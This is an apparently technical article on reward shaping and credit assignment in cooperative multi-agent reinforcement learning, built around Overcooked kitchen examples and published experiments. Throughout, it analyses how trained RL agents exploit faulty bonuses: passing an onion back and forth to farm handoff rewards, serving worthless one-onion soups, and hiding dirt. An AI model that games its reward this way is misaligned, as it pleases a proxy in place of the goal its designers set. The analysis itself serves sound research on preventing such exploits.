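The condition on final states also applies to teams. Grześ considered a version of this game that ends as soon as the players fail to match. If that final state has a large enough potential, failing to match becomes a new equilibrium, because no later step subtracts the bonus the players received for reaching it.

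### Paying once per item

A simpler fix is to give the handoff bonus only the first time each onion crosses the counter. Passing one onion back and forth then earns b in total instead of 100b.

Giving the bonus only once per onion stops the loop, but a team can still farm the bonus with new onions because the dispenser never runs out. If fetching and passing a new onion takes 8 steps, a team that does nothing else makes 50 rewarded handoffs in an episode and earns 50b. That beats cooking when 50b > 200 + 30b, or b > 10, so the rule raises the threshold from 2.86 to 10 without removing it. The designer could also stop giving the bonus after 30 handoffs in an episode. A team that never cooks could then earn at most 30b, which is 200 points less than a team that makes ten soups, whatever the value of b.

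One-time bonuses also require a memory of which ones have been earned. If two onions look the same but only one can still earn a bonus, an agent that can't tell them apart can't predict its reward. Ng, Harada and Russell faced a similar problem in an experiment where an agent had to collect numbered flags in order. As Klassen describes, they added the flags already collected to the state. In a kitchen with many onions, the extra information could make learning harder.

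A one-time bonus also can't reward useful repetition. A cook might sensibly hand back an onion to clear space and need it again later, but the second handoff would earn nothing. Unlike a potential-based reward, a one-time bonus also doesn't penalize the team for undoing its progress.

### Fading the bonus out

Designers can also reduce the bonus to zero during training, as Carroll and colleagues did in the original Overcooked experiments and the developers of the language model Kimi K2.5 did with rewards for delegation. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) gives a typical formula:

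training reward = task reward + α(t) × shaping reward, where α(t) = max(0, 1 − t/H)

Here t is the number of training steps so far, and H is the number of steps over which the bonus fades. In that study, H was 60 million, the full length of training.

In the onion example, the bonus starts at 4 and falls below the threshold of 2.86 after about 29% of the fading period, at which point skilled cooks would earn more by cooking. But a team that has spent all that time passing an onion hasn't learned to cook well. If it would need 100 steps to make a soup, cooking earns more than the loop only once the bonus drops below about 0.91, 77% of the way through the period. The team then has less than a quarter of the period left to learn to cook, with very little bonus to guide it.

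Fading the bonuses too early can also hurt learning. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) reports that the standard algorithm PPO could not learn Forced Coordination within a million steps without shaping. A team that loses its bonuses before it can cook may also fail to learn the task.

The experiments in Wang, Chuang and colleagues' *CooT* (2026) show how much a faded bonus can help compared with no bonus at all. They used HSP and MEP, two methods that train an agent with a varied population of partners, and tested the agents with partners they hadn't met before. The bonuses faded over 10 million training steps. These are the average returns:

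| Layout | HSP, faded bonus | HSP, no bonus | MEP, faded bonus | MEP, no bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 41.1 | 10.2 | 40.3 | 4.6 |
| Counter Circuit | 21.4 | 8.3 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 134.0 | 130.9 | 127.4 | 133.5 |
| Average of all five layouts | 56.2 | 38.8 | 41.8 | 34.0 |

The faded bonus helped most in Coordination Ring. It made little difference in Asymmetric Advantages, where a competent partner could have earned much of the score alone. Wang and colleagues did not include agents whose bonus stayed constant, so their results support using bonuses early in training but don't show that fading the bonuses prevents agents from exploiting them.

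*Emergent collective intelligence from massive-agent cooperation and competition* (2023), a study of a strategy game with many cooperating units, comes closer to that comparison. Training on wins and losses alone produced a win rate of about 0%, and with dense rewards alone the win rate levelled off at about 50%. Switching from dense rewards to a reward for owning cities, and finally to a reward for winning, raised it above 90%. The dense rewards were evidently useful for learning basic skills but a poor final objective. However, the plateau at 50% doesn't prove that the agents were looping, since a dense reward can also fail to teach the skills that win games.

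*Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017) describes a similar approach with simulated humanoids. The agents first earned rewards for basic skills such as standing and walking forward. These rewards gradually fell to zero, so the agents spent most of their training with only the reward for winning.

### Constraining the exploit

A *constraint* limits how often agents can do something the designer doesn't want, or penalizes them for doing it. In the kitchen, the designer could keep the handoff bonus but subtract 2b from the reward each time an onion goes back to the supplier's side. This penalty would cancel the 2b in bonuses that the agents earn from each round trip.

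Osei tried adding a penalty to the cleaning robot's training reward. The robot lost 2 points whenever it covered a patch of dirt, and another 2 if it ended the episode still carrying dirt. Covering a patch still earned 1 point from the sensor, so the robot lost 1 point overall each time it did so.

The penalised agent's final policy covered no patches and delivered two of the four, while the original agent's covered two and delivered none. Both had a final sensor score of 23, so the sensor score alone would not have shown the improvement. The penalised agent also received a penalty of 1, which means it picked up a third patch and never delivered it. The paper is therefore wrong to describe this agent as free of abandonment, although the agent did stop hiding dirt.

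The penalty may not account for all of the improvement. The new agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of a robot delivering dirt as intended. In an earlier version, a bug overwrote these demonstrations during training, and the agent's true performance fell back towards that of the original agent. The demonstrations evidently mattered, and Osei did not test the penalty without them.

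Both agents also received potential-based shaping, which rewarded them for approaching the dirt or the bin. The shaping didn't fix the fault in the sensor's reward, so the original agent still covered dirt.

The study's strongest result is mathematical. Every patch that disappears from the sensor's view has been delivered, covered or picked up and abandoned, so

gain in sensor score = patches delivered + total cost.

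If the designer could guarantee that the total cost never exceeded some limit K, the number of patches delivered in every episode would be at least the gain in the sensor score minus K. Osei trained the agent with a penalty, which discourages the exploit without forbidding it, and left a hard limit for future work.

The equation requires listing every way to satisfy the sensor without cleaning, which is possible in a tiny grid where the robot carries one patch at a time. In a larger task, a constraint doesn't protect against exploits the designer hasn't thought of. It can also discourage useful behaviour. For example, a penalty for passing onions back would punish a cook who returns one because the pots are full.

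## Bonuses for cooperative steps that stop serving the team

The onion loop was an invented example, but two experiments have produced similar failures in trained teams. In both, agents earned bonuses for a step the task requires. In one experiment the teams served fewer soups than without the bonus, and in the other they served soups that earned nothing.

### A bonus for handoffs

Sheng and Paleja tested a handoff bonus in kitchens with three cooks. In their Pipeline layout, the cooks have to complete a long chain of steps before an onion reaches a pot. Sheng and Paleja hand-wrote simple rules for this layout that gave each cook a role in passing objects along. Teams trained with MAPPO scored 68% less than a team following these rules, and teams trained with HAPPO, a related algorithm, scored 63% less. The trained teams had not learned to pass well, so a handoff bonus was an obvious thing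 to try.

A handoff counted when one agent dropped an item and another picked it up within a short time. Sheng and Paleja added this bonus to the usual Overcooked rewards, leaving out the one for picking up a dish, and trained teams with MAPPO, using 12 random seeds in each of two layouts. These are the average returns and standard deviations:

| Layout | Without handoff bonus | With handoff bonus |
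|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 105.1 ± 16.8 | 48.0 ± 47.7 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 176.7 ± 26.9 | 107.7 ± 80.5 |

The average score fell by 54% in Pipeline and by 39% in Asymmetric Advantages. The scores appear to include the 3-point and 5-point bonuses, since many of the best runs have scores that are not multiples of 20. If so, a complete soup is worth 34 points, and the average Pipeline team went from about 3.1 soups per episode to about 1.4.

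However, the average is a poor guide to a typical run. Returns can't be negative, so a standard deviation as large as the average means the runs did not cluster around 48. Six runs at 0 and six at 96 would give an average of 48 and a standard deviation of about 50. In Asymmetric Advantages, four runs at 0 and eight at 160 would give an average of 107 and a standard deviation of 79. Other combinations are possible, but in both of these examples some teams serve nothing and the others score almost as well as teams without the bonus.

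This fits Sheng and Paleja's explanation that some runs can get stuck exchanging items repeatedly for the immediate reward, while others largely ignore the bonus. They don't report handoff counts or scores for individual runs, so we can't check how many teams did each. The fall in average scores is unlikely to be chance, since it is almost four standard errors in Pipeline and nearly three in Asymmetric Advantages. But a designer who trained only one team could have seen it perform fairly normally and concluded that the bonus was harmless.

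Sheng and Paleja also don't give the size of the bonus or compare several sizes. A smaller bonus, or one that faded during training, might have done less damage.

### Soups that earned nothing

In the other experiment, Urgun and Gungor trained teams in Forced Coordination with Overcooked's built-in bonuses and no others, giving each bonus to the cook who performed the step. They used version 1.1.0 of the simulator, in which cooking can start before a recipe is complete. *Bringing the Human to the Artificial*, a King's College London exhibition that includes the game, describes the same rule, under which a player can start the soup once one ingredient is in the pot, though the pot can hold three. A delivered soup earned the 20 points only if it contained three onions, but picking up any cooked soup earned a 5-point bonus.

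| Step | One-onion soup | Three-onion soup |
|---|---|---|
| Placing onions in the pot | 3 | 9 |
| Starting to cook | 0 | 0 |
| Picking up a dish | 3 | 3 |
| Picking up the soup | 5 | 5 |
| Delivering the soup | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 11 | 37 |

A worthless one-onion soup takes about ten interactions, and a three-onion soup takes at least seventeen. The full recipe still earns about twice as much per interaction, so skilled cooks would do better to follow it. The built-in bonuses made the one-onion soup much easier to learn but did not make it the best policy, whereas a large enough handoff bonus does make the onion loop the best policy.

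Suppose an untrained cook drops an onion in the pot and earns 3 points. If it then happens to press "interact" with empty hands while facing the pot, the soup starts cooking with only one onion, and the cook loses no points. When it later scoops the soup into a dish, it earns 5 points. Delivering the soup earns nothing, but it frees the cook's hands to begin again. Training makes all the rewarded steps more likely. To discover the 20-point reward, the cook would have to wait for two more onions to come across the counter before starting the soup, delaying the 5 points for a reward it has never received.

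In 150 test episodes, five trained teams delivered 407 soups, all of them invalid. Of these, 386 contained a single onion. Five more teams, trained with different seeds, had an average return of 0.4, which amounts to three valid soups in another 150 episodes.

Urgun and Gungor conclude that the teams learned to exploit the pickup bonus. But who receives the bonuses evidently matters too, because the teams whose cooks shared the same bonuses equally delivered only 1.2 invalid soups per episode, along with about three valid ones.

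How well a bonus tracks progress also depends on the game's rules. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans* describes a version of Overcooked in which a pot starts cooking automatically once it is full. A cook can't start a one-onion soup in that version, so a pickup bonus is a much better sign of progress. Copying the standard bonuses into a simulator with different rules can therefore introduce a fault, even if the bonus values stay the same.

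Constant bonuses do not always ruin a team's performance. Urgun kept the same three bonuses constant for about 5 million training steps in another implementation of the game. In one layout, the trained cooks made nine deliveries per episode, but they left the second of their two pots empty in all eight recorded episodes.

### Rewarding influence on a teammate

The team received bonuses for two steps that look like teamwork, passing an onion and collecting a soup, before either step had helped. A handoff helps only if the next cook takes the onion towards a pot, and collecting a soup helps only if the delivery then earns something.

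As an alternative to the handoff bonus, Sheng and Paleja propose *influence shaping*, which rewards an action for making a teammate more likely to follow it up. The idea builds on *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), in which Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues rewarded agents for changing what other agents do. Their method compares a teammate's action probabilities, given what the agent did, with the average of those probabilities over the actions the agent might have taken instead. The reward increases with the difference.

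Jaques and colleagues tested the influence reward in two apple-gathering games, and groups with the reward earned more in total than groups without it. One agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so a neighbour that saw it move could infer that there were apples outside the neighbour's own view.

In Sheng and Paleja's version, they calculate the *salient action* at each time step, which is the action expected to cause the largest change in where the agents and objects are and who is holding what. A teammate j follows up (yⱼ = 1) if it takes the salient action within the next K steps, with K set to 4.

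Two models, which they train alongside the agents, predict whether this will happen. The baseline model ωⱼ uses only the agents' joint observation o. The other model, qᵢⱼ, also uses the action aᵢ that agent i has just taken. In a team of n agents, agent i's influence reward is:

rᵢ = 1/(n − 1) × Σ max( qᵢⱼ(yⱼ = 1 | o, aᵢ) − ωⱼ(yⱼ = 1 | o), 0 )

The sum is over all of agent i's teammates. The reward is the average increase in the predicted chance of a follow-up, with any decrease counted as zero.

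Suppose a supplier lays an onion on a counter. The baseline gives the next cook a 30% chance of following up, and taking the supplier's action into account raises this to 50%. The third cook's chance stays at 20%. The supplier's reward is then (0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.1, which Sheng and Paleja multiply by 5 before adding it to the ordinary reward. In their experiments, the values before multiplication were much smaller, typically around 0.001 per step.

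With influence shaping, MAPPO teams averaged 155.5 ± 48.4 in Pipeline, compared with 105.1 for ordinary MAPPO and 48.0 with the handoff bonus. In Asymmetric Advantages they averaged 195.6 ± 23.5, compared with 176.7 and 107.7. The improvement over ordinary MAPPO is clear in Pipeline but less certain in Asymmetric Advantages, where it is less than two standard errors. Even in Pipeline, the teams scored less than half as much as the hand-written rules.

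Sheng and Paleja also tested 14 combinations of layout and team size, with two to four cooks. Influence shaping raised MAPPO's average in all 14 and HAPPO's in 12. A method with influence shaping had the best average in eight combinations, all in layouts such as Pipeline and Forced Coordination. In the more open layouts, ordinary self-play, where agents learn with copies of themselves, usually did best. Influence shaping seems most useful when work must pass from one agent to another.

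It is also sensitive to the time allowed for a follow-up. In Pipeline, allowing four steps instead of one raised the average return by 31.7%, but the return with seven steps was 32.1% lower than with four. One step is often too short for a teammate to walk to the right tile. With seven, a teammate may well take the salient action anyway, so the label is weaker evidence of what the first agent caused.

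In a test outside the kitchen, Sheng and Paleja trained three attackers in a football simulator to score against three defenders and a goalkeeper. Over ten episodes, the attackers with influence shaping scored seven goals and those without it scored one. With shaping, passes rose from 6.3% to 9.0% of the attackers' actions on the ball, and they spent 42.9% less time holding the ball without passing. The extra goals are better evidence that the team improved than the extra passes, since a bonus for passes could also produce more passing. Sheng and Paleja call the test preliminary, and with only ten episodes it doesn't show how reliably other training runs would improve.

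### Could agents game the influence reward?

Sheng and Paleja acknowledge that "raw influence need not be task-beneficial". Their formula doesn't measure whether a follow-up is useful. The salient action is the one that changes the kitchen most, so carrying an onion away from the pots could count as much as carrying it towards them. Since the cooks have only six actions, the salient one is probably often "interact", regardless of what the teammate uses it for.

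The formula gives some protection against loops. If two cooks always pass an onion back and forth, the baseline model can predict the next pickup from the state of the kitchen alone. Knowing the first cook's action then barely improves the prediction, so the reward shrinks. A plain handoff bonus stays the same size however predictable the handoffs become.

Agents could get around this by making their responses depend on a signal. Suppose a cook follows up half the time, and a teammate's action always determines whether it will. The influence reward is then 0.5 when the signal is given and 0 when it isn't, for an average of 0.25. This is the highest average possible if both models predict accurately. Multiplied by 5, it comes to 1.25 points per step, or 500 over a 400-step episode. Real agents would be unlikely to get near 500 points, which is more than three times the 155.5 that the Pipeline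 teams earned. Influence stayed a minor part of the reward in these experiments because its typical values were tiny, though the formula allows much larger ones.

Jaques and colleagues also accept that an agent may influence another in a non-cooperative way. An agent that stands in a doorway, for instance, changes what its teammate does next. They argue that the problem disappears when agents influence each other only through messages. The listener's actions are trained only on the reward from the game, so it should ignore messages that don't help it earn more. Sheng and Paleja's teams lack this safeguard because their training procedure averages the influence rewards across the team, so an agent also gains by responding to its teammates.

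Rewarding agents for influence can lead them to value steps that don't help the team. In *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) placed two agents in a maze with four rooms. Standing on one switch opened the doors to all three other rooms, and each of those rooms had a switch for its own door. The agents earned a reward only when they reached one particular room, so the other two doors were useless. Agents rewarded for influence alone still valued all three doors equally after 7,400 training updates.

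Wang and colleagues then weighted the influence by the value of the situation the teammate ended up in. With this change, the agents came to favour the useful door and performed better. The weighting can slow learning, because the agents must first learn which situations are valuable. In a simpler maze where every door was useful, they learned faster with the unweighted reward.

*PIMAEX* (2025) proposes a related correction that gives an agent a share of its teammate's reward in proportion to its influence on that teammate. The share is negative if the influence leads to a bad result.

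Influence-style rewards can also keep a team using a mediocre strategy. *PMIC* (2022) describes a task in which two agents do best by catching target A together and less well by catching target C. The researchers rewarded the agents for a strong statistical link between the state and their joint actions. The agents quickly learned to catch A when the researchers fitted this reward to examples of catching A, but settled on C when the examples showed agents catching C.

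In these experiments, influence rewards led agents to waste effort on useless interactions and reinforced second-best ones. None of them shows a team farming influence the way some teams apparently farmed handoffs, so the signalling trick remains a theoretical possibility.

Sheng and Paleja use influence shaping only to train a pool of five practice teams, then check each team's performance in the game. The final agent gets a small extra reward when play starts to resemble that of the higher-scoring teams. They tested this agent with 30 people, in three layouts with either one or two people on the team. It scored significantly higher than both rival agents in Forced Coordination with two people and in Pipeline with one. The study doesn't show how much of this advantage came from influence shaping.

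### Partners who trained with different bonuses

In the examples so far, all members of a team learned from the same bonuses. In practice, agents with the same goal may come from different designers. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (Powell, Yu and Tokekar, 2026) gives the example of self-driving cars from several companies, which all try to reach a destination but weigh speed and safety differently.

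The tests used three Overcooked layouts. The shaping reward had six parts: bonuses for placing an ingredient, picking up a dish and picking up a soup, and rewards for being near the dishes, a pot or a soup. Each part's weight could range from 0 to 10. The test partners had trained with randomly chosen weights, and the agents under test had no information about those weights.

Powell and colleagues started from TrajeDi, a method that trains one agent to work with a varied population of partners. They also combined ten such agents into an *ensemble*, which takes whichever action most of its members choose. In some ensembles, every member had trained with the same weights. In others, each had trained with different weights, which the researchers chose in four ways:

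- at random
- by asking a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to propose them from 41 earlier results
- with a small neural network that learned from the same 41 results to predict which weights would work well
- by sampling evenly across the whole range of each weight

These are the average task rewards with the unfamiliar partners:

| Agent under test | Random3 | Random0_Medium | Unident_S |
|---|---|---|---|
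| One agent | 20.6 | 15.0 | 22.5 |
| Ten agents, same weights | 67.4 | 36.2 | 35.8 |
| Ten agents, random weights | 85.6 | 49.3 | 54.2 |
| Ten agents, language model's weights | 104.1 | 47.1 | 72.5 |
| Ten agents, neural network's weights | 123.2 | 59.3 | 78.5 |
| Ten agents, evenly spread weights | 131.4 | 58.7 | 69.7 |

A single agent worked poorly with these partners. Voting helped a good deal even when all ten ensemble members had trained with the same weights, and training them with different weights helped further. The best choice of weights raised the task reward above that of the same-weights ensemble by 95% in Random3, 64% in Random0_Medium and 119% in Unident_S.

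Agents that learned from different bonuses can therefore work together, but they do so much better if their training prepared them for the differences. The study doesn't show how much of the original difficulty came from the bonuses, because Powell and colleagues did not run the same test with unfamiliar partners trained on matching weights. Agents often struggle with new partners for other reasons, such as having learned different routines.

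The weights the neural network produced covered only 63% of the available range on average, while the evenly spread weights covered 97%. The two methods still performed about equally well, so variety was not the only thing that mattered. The network mostly set very high weights for the three event bonuses, averaging 9.5 or more out of 10. Large event bonuses evidently didn't stop these agents from learning to cooperate.

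Powell and colleagues also reported the shaped reward, which includes the bonuses. In Random0_Medium, the ensemble with the language model's weights had the highest shaped reward of all, at 146.1, but the lowest task reward of the four ensembles with varied weights. The ensemble with random weights had a shaped reward of 94.2 but a slightly higher task reward, so choosing between the two by shaped reward would have meant picking the one that did worse at the task.

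## How the choice of who is paid changes cooperation

Even a bonus for a useful step can undermine cooperation if it goes to the wrong agent. The *credit allocation* is the rule that decides which agents receive the reward for an event. In Forced Coordination, Urgun and Gungor changed only this rule, keeping the team's total reward for each event the same, and cooperation almost disappeared.

### Paying one cook or both

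In one set of teams, the cooks split each standard Overcooked bonus equally. In the other, the cook who performed the step kept it all. Both sets split the 20 points for a delivered soup. Each cook would earn the following from one three-onion soup:

| Step | Supplier, bonuses shared | Cook, bonuses shared | Supplier, acting cook paid | Cook, acting cook paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing three onions | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 9 |
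| Picking up a dish | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Picking up the soup | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 5 |
| Delivering the soup | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 18.5 | 18.5 | 13 | 24 |

The teams that shared the bonuses had an average return of 65.6, against 0.4 for the others.

The supplier gains from cooperating under either rule, since a complete soup earns it 13 points even without placement credit. But an untrained supplier has not yet learned this. If the cook keeps the placement bonuses, the supplier earns nothing when its first onions go into the pot, and is rewarded only later, when a dish becomes useful or the cook delivers a soup. It faces much the same problem as the teams that trained on the task reward alone and never delivered anything.

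The dish bonus may explain why these suppliers passed any onions. The cook can start a soup with one onion, and a dish then becomes useful and lets the supplier earn 3 points. This explanation would fit the hundreds of worthless one-onion soups that teams with this reward delivered.

Those soups make the comparison harder to interpret, because the failing teams had both an easy exploit and a supplier that received little reward. A second test largely avoids this problem. Urgun and Gungor had a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, revise the reward so that it discouraged soups with too few onions and gave the supplier more credit. When the cook placed an onion, the cook received 4.5 points and the supplier 1.5. The researchers then trained new teams with the same reward, except that all 6 points went to the cook.

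Useful placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode. The average return fell from about 68 to 0.4, and it dropped in all five seeds. The researchers replayed the test episodes and confirmed that the team's total shaping reward had not changed. A share of 1.5 points per onion was evidently enough to keep the supplier working.

The supplier's share also mattered while the language model was revising the reward. In one trial run, penalizing worthless soups eliminated them, but the team delivered no valid soups either. Adding shared credit for placements and a small penalty for holding a dish too early raised the return to 110.7.

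These results depend on the learning algorithm. Urgun and Gungor used a version of MAPPO that updates each cook's behaviour from that cook's own reward. Many cooperative algorithms instead train every agent on a single team reward. With a team reward, a placement would count for 6 points under either rule, so the split would have no effect. The tests also cover only one layout, in which the team needs the supplier's onions.

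### Progress towards the wrong food

An agent can also earn rewards for moves that hinder the team. In Urgun and Gungor's foraging task, where two agents must load each piece of food together, the hand-designed reward encouraged each agent to approach the food nearest to it, wherever its teammate was.

Suppose two pieces of food remain. Agent A is 2 steps from food X and 5 from food Y, while agent B is 9 steps from X and 4 from Y. They can meet soonest at Y, after 5 steps. If A steps towards X, it earns a reward for getting closer to its nearest food but moves to 6 steps from Y. If both agents keep following their own rewards, each ends up beside a different piece of food that it can't load alone.

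In recorded play, moves like A's earned an average reward of +0.056, while moves that brought the team closer to its common target earned +0.031. The comparison slightly favors the first group, because it contains only moves towards an agent's nearest food, which this reward was designed to encourage. Even so, the reward encouraged some moves that made a joint load harder.

This reward has the form of potential-based shaping, with a separate potential for each agent, so in theory it should leave the equilibria unchanged, but it can still draw agents apart while they learn. The language model's revised reward gave −0.010 for the misdirected moves and +0.086 for progress towards the common target. Teams trained with it loaded all the food in 75.3% of episodes, compared with 43.3% for the original reward. Since the revision changed both values, the result doesn't show how much of the improvement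 came from removing the misdirected reward.

### Difference rewards

Another way to pay an agent for its contribution is to compare the team's score with the score it would have had without that agent. The *difference reward* for agent i is

D_i = G(z) − G(z without i)

where z is a record of what all the agents did and G is the team's score. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, a paper first published in 2002, call a reward of this type the "wonderful life utility". The name refers to the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what the world would be like if he had never lived.

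For an invented example, suppose cooks A and B work in an open kitchen with one pot. Either can make soup alone, and each soup is worth 20 points. Without A, B would deliver four soups. A has three options:

| What A does | A's soups | B's soups | Team score | A's reward for its own soups | A's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands idle | 0 | 4 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes its own soup | 4 | 2 | 120 | 80 | 40 |
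| Brings B onions and dishes | 0 | 7 | 140 | 0 | 60 |

If A earns points only for soups it delivers, it will compete with B for the pot. The difference reward penalizes A for the two soups B loses as a result and credits A for the three extra soups B makes with A's help.

The agents' difference rewards need not add up to the team's score. If A only fetches ingredients, the team would deliver nothing without B, so B's difference reward is the full team score of 140. A's is 60, so the two cooks receive 200 points in total.

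### Factoredness

Wolpert and Tumer describe a system as *factored* if a change in one agent's behaviour raises that agent's reward exactly when it raises the team's score. *Factoredness* turns this into a measure: the share of changes in an agent's action that move its own reward and the team's score in the same direction. Cook A has three options, so there are three changes to compare:

| Change in what A does | Team score | Reward for own soups | Difference reward |
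|---|---|---|---|
| From idling to making soup | +40 | +80 | +40 |
| From idling to helping B | +60 | 0 | +60 |
| From making soup to helping B | +20 | −80 | +20 |
| Factoredness | | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The difference reward matches the team's score in every row because its second term, the score without A, stays at 80 whatever A does. Any change in the team's score therefore changes A's reward by the same amount. A shared reward is also fully factored, since each agent's reward is the team's score.

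Designers can calculate factoredness without training any agents. Agogino and Tumer developed a method for comparing rewards for simulated rovers in *Analyzing and Visualizing Multiagent Rewards in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments*. In their harder test, the method selected good rewards about a hundred times faster than full simulations.

Individual rewards can add up to the team's score and still conflict with it, as they do in the kitchen above. Wolpert and Tumer illustrate this with Braess' paradox, in which a new road slows everyone down. Six drivers travel between two towns by two routes. Each route has one road that takes 10 units of time per car on it and another that takes 50 units plus 1 per car. With three drivers on each route, every trip takes 83 units. A fast new road then connects the two roads that take 10 units per car, creating a third route. The drivers settle with two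 on each route, and every trip takes 92 units.

A driver who switched from the new road to one of the old routes would raise their own cost from 92 to 93, so no driver does. Yet that switch would reduce the group's total cost from 552 to 524. A difference reward would credit the driver with the full 28-unit reduction.

### Limits of difference rewards

To calculate a difference reward, the designer must decide what would remain without the agent. Suppose a supplier passes three onions to a cook, who turns them into a soup worth 20 points. If the designer deletes only the supplier's own actions from the record, the cook's delivery remains, and the supplier receives 20 − 20 = 0. If the designer also deletes everything that followed from those actions, the soup disappears, and the supplier receives 20 − 0 = 20.

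Wolpert and Tumer's proof requires the second method, but tracing everything an agent affected can be hard in practice. They used a rough estimate in their simulations of data networks, where an agent at each router chose routes for the traffic. The estimate still worked well. Routing costs were up to 32% higher when the routers instead chose the lowest-cost path for their own traffic. A more recent method, in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), removes one agent while holding the others fixed, and needs only a few extra evaluations per prompt.

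Difference rewards also arrive no sooner than the score they are based on. If that score counts only delivered soups, an untrained supplier and cook both receive zero until they deliver one. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) calls tasks like this tightly coupled, because the team receives no reward until a minimum number of agents coordinate. It proposes adding a separate reward for coordinated exploration.

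Including bonuses in the score would make the difference reward arrive earlier, but would also preserve any fault in the bonuses. In the onion loop example, with a bonus of 4, the team earned 400 points by passing one onion back and forth and 320 by cooking. Neither is possible without both cooks, so each cook's difference reward equals the team's full score, and both would still do better by passing the onion than by cooking.

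### Lazy agents

A shared reward has a different weakness. It gives an agent that contributes nothing as much as one that does all the work. An agent that learns to do little or nothing is called a *lazy agent*. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two soccer players whose shared reward is the number of goals. Once one player becomes the better scorer, the team does worse on average when the other one shoots, so the weaker player learns to avoid shooting and never improves.

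A lazy agent is a weaker player that idles because its experiments make the team's results worse. Idling doesn't save it any effort, although researchers often compare lazy agents to free riders. Shared rewards can also mislead an agent when a teammate scores where the agent can't see it, since the agent may learn to repeat whatever it was doing at the time.

Both problems get worse as teams grow. If agents' contributions vary independently and equally, each agent accounts for half the variance in the team's score in a team of two, but only 1% in a team of 100. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) describes a similar dilution of credit in teams of language models.

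Sunehag and colleagues proposed *value decomposition*, which learns to split the estimate of the team's future reward into one part per agent:

Q(all histories, all actions) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂) + …

Here hᵢ is what agent i has seen and done so far, and aᵢ is its next action. The environment still gives only a team reward, but each agent chooses its actions using its own part of the estimate. The researchers tested this on seven two-player maze tasks, with ten training runs for each method. Value decomposition did much better than training the agents independently on the team reward or treating them as a single agent.

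It did not always prevent laziness. In one game where players fetched objects through a single narrow corridor, one player still became lazy when each had its own neural network. When both used the same network, with a label for each player's role, they learned the task perfectly. Sharing a network makes it harder for one player to become skilled while the other learns nothing.

Sharing a network does not fully solve the problem. Urgun and Gungor's two cooks also shared one, but the supplier still stopped working when it lost its placement credit, presumably because the network could detect which side of the counter it was controlling.

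Other researchers try to identify which agents deserve credit. *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments* (2023) looks for causal links between each agent's observations and the team's reward. *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (2025) uses a language model's rankings to create individual rewards. In one rescue-game episode, an agent lost reward when its teammate made significant progress and it did nothing special. This discourages idling, but it might also penalise an agent for sensibly waiting while a teammate passes through a corridor.

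### Comparing the rules in practice

Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014), in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, compared individual, shared and difference rewards in a crowding problem. One hundred agents are divided among five sections of a beach. A section with x agents is worth x·e^(−x/7), which is highest when x is 7, and the team's score is the sum over all sections. The team scores highest when seven agents go to each of four sections and the other 72 crowd into the fifth.

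Agents with individual rewards did poorly, those with a shared reward did significantly better, and those with difference rewards did best. The formula shows why individual rewards fail. With an individual reward, an agent in the crowd receives the value of its own section, about 0.002. It would receive 2.55 if it moved to a section with seven agents, but the move would lower that section's value from 2.58. Its difference reward would be about −0.02 for moving and −0.0003 for staying, so with difference rewards it does better to stay.

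Devlin and colleagues also combined difference rewards with potential-based shaping, and the agents learned up to 23.8 times faster. But the potential specified which section each agent should aim for, so it already contained much of the solution.

Shared rewards can still work well with more than two agents. *Avalon-M1* (2026) notes that in the strategy game StarCraft, agents that shared a network and trained with PPO on the team reward alone performed as well as agents trained with methods that estimate each agent's contribution. A designer who already has a reliable team reward may therefore gain little from estimating individual contributions.

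Akella (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping*, tested whether agents could learn useful rewards for themselves. Three agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding. Each used a small neural network to learn an additional shaping reward from its own observations. These agents averaged −24.20, no better than the −23.19 of independent agents without learned rewards. MAPPO, which uses information about the whole environment during training, scored 1.92.

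This is weak evidence against individual rewards in general. The study covers one task and three random seeds, and MAPPO's advantage may come from its extra information during training rather than from who received the reward.

The scores are also hard to interpret because MAPPO's teams, despite their higher score, covered an average of only 0.27 landmarks, compared with 0.89 for the agents with learned rewards and 0.96 for the independent ones. Akella attributes the higher score to better positioning as a team. But the paper's reward formula uses each agent's distance to its own nearest landmark, so a team could also score well by gathering near one landmark and ignoring the others.

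Designers can also combine individual and shared rewards. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes how OpenAI trained a team of five agents to play the battle game Dota 2, using a setting called *team spirit*, τ:

reward for agent i = (1 − τ) × its own reward + τ × the team's average reward

If one agent on a team of five earns 10 points and the others earn nothing, a team spirit of 0 gives that agent all 10, while a team spirit of 1 splits the points equally, so everyone gets 2. At 0.5, that agent gets 6 and each teammate gets 1. OpenAI found that lower values gave the agents clearer feedback early in training, when they were learning to fight individually.

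Urgun and Gungor's rules fit the same formula. For the placement bonus, the equal split corresponds to a team spirit of 1, the acting-cook rule to 0, and the split of 4.5 and 1.5 to 0.5. Starting training with a team spirit near 0 would be a poor choice in Forced Coordination, because the supplier can't earn any of the placement credit by practising alone.

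## Why harder optimisation pulls proxy and goal apart

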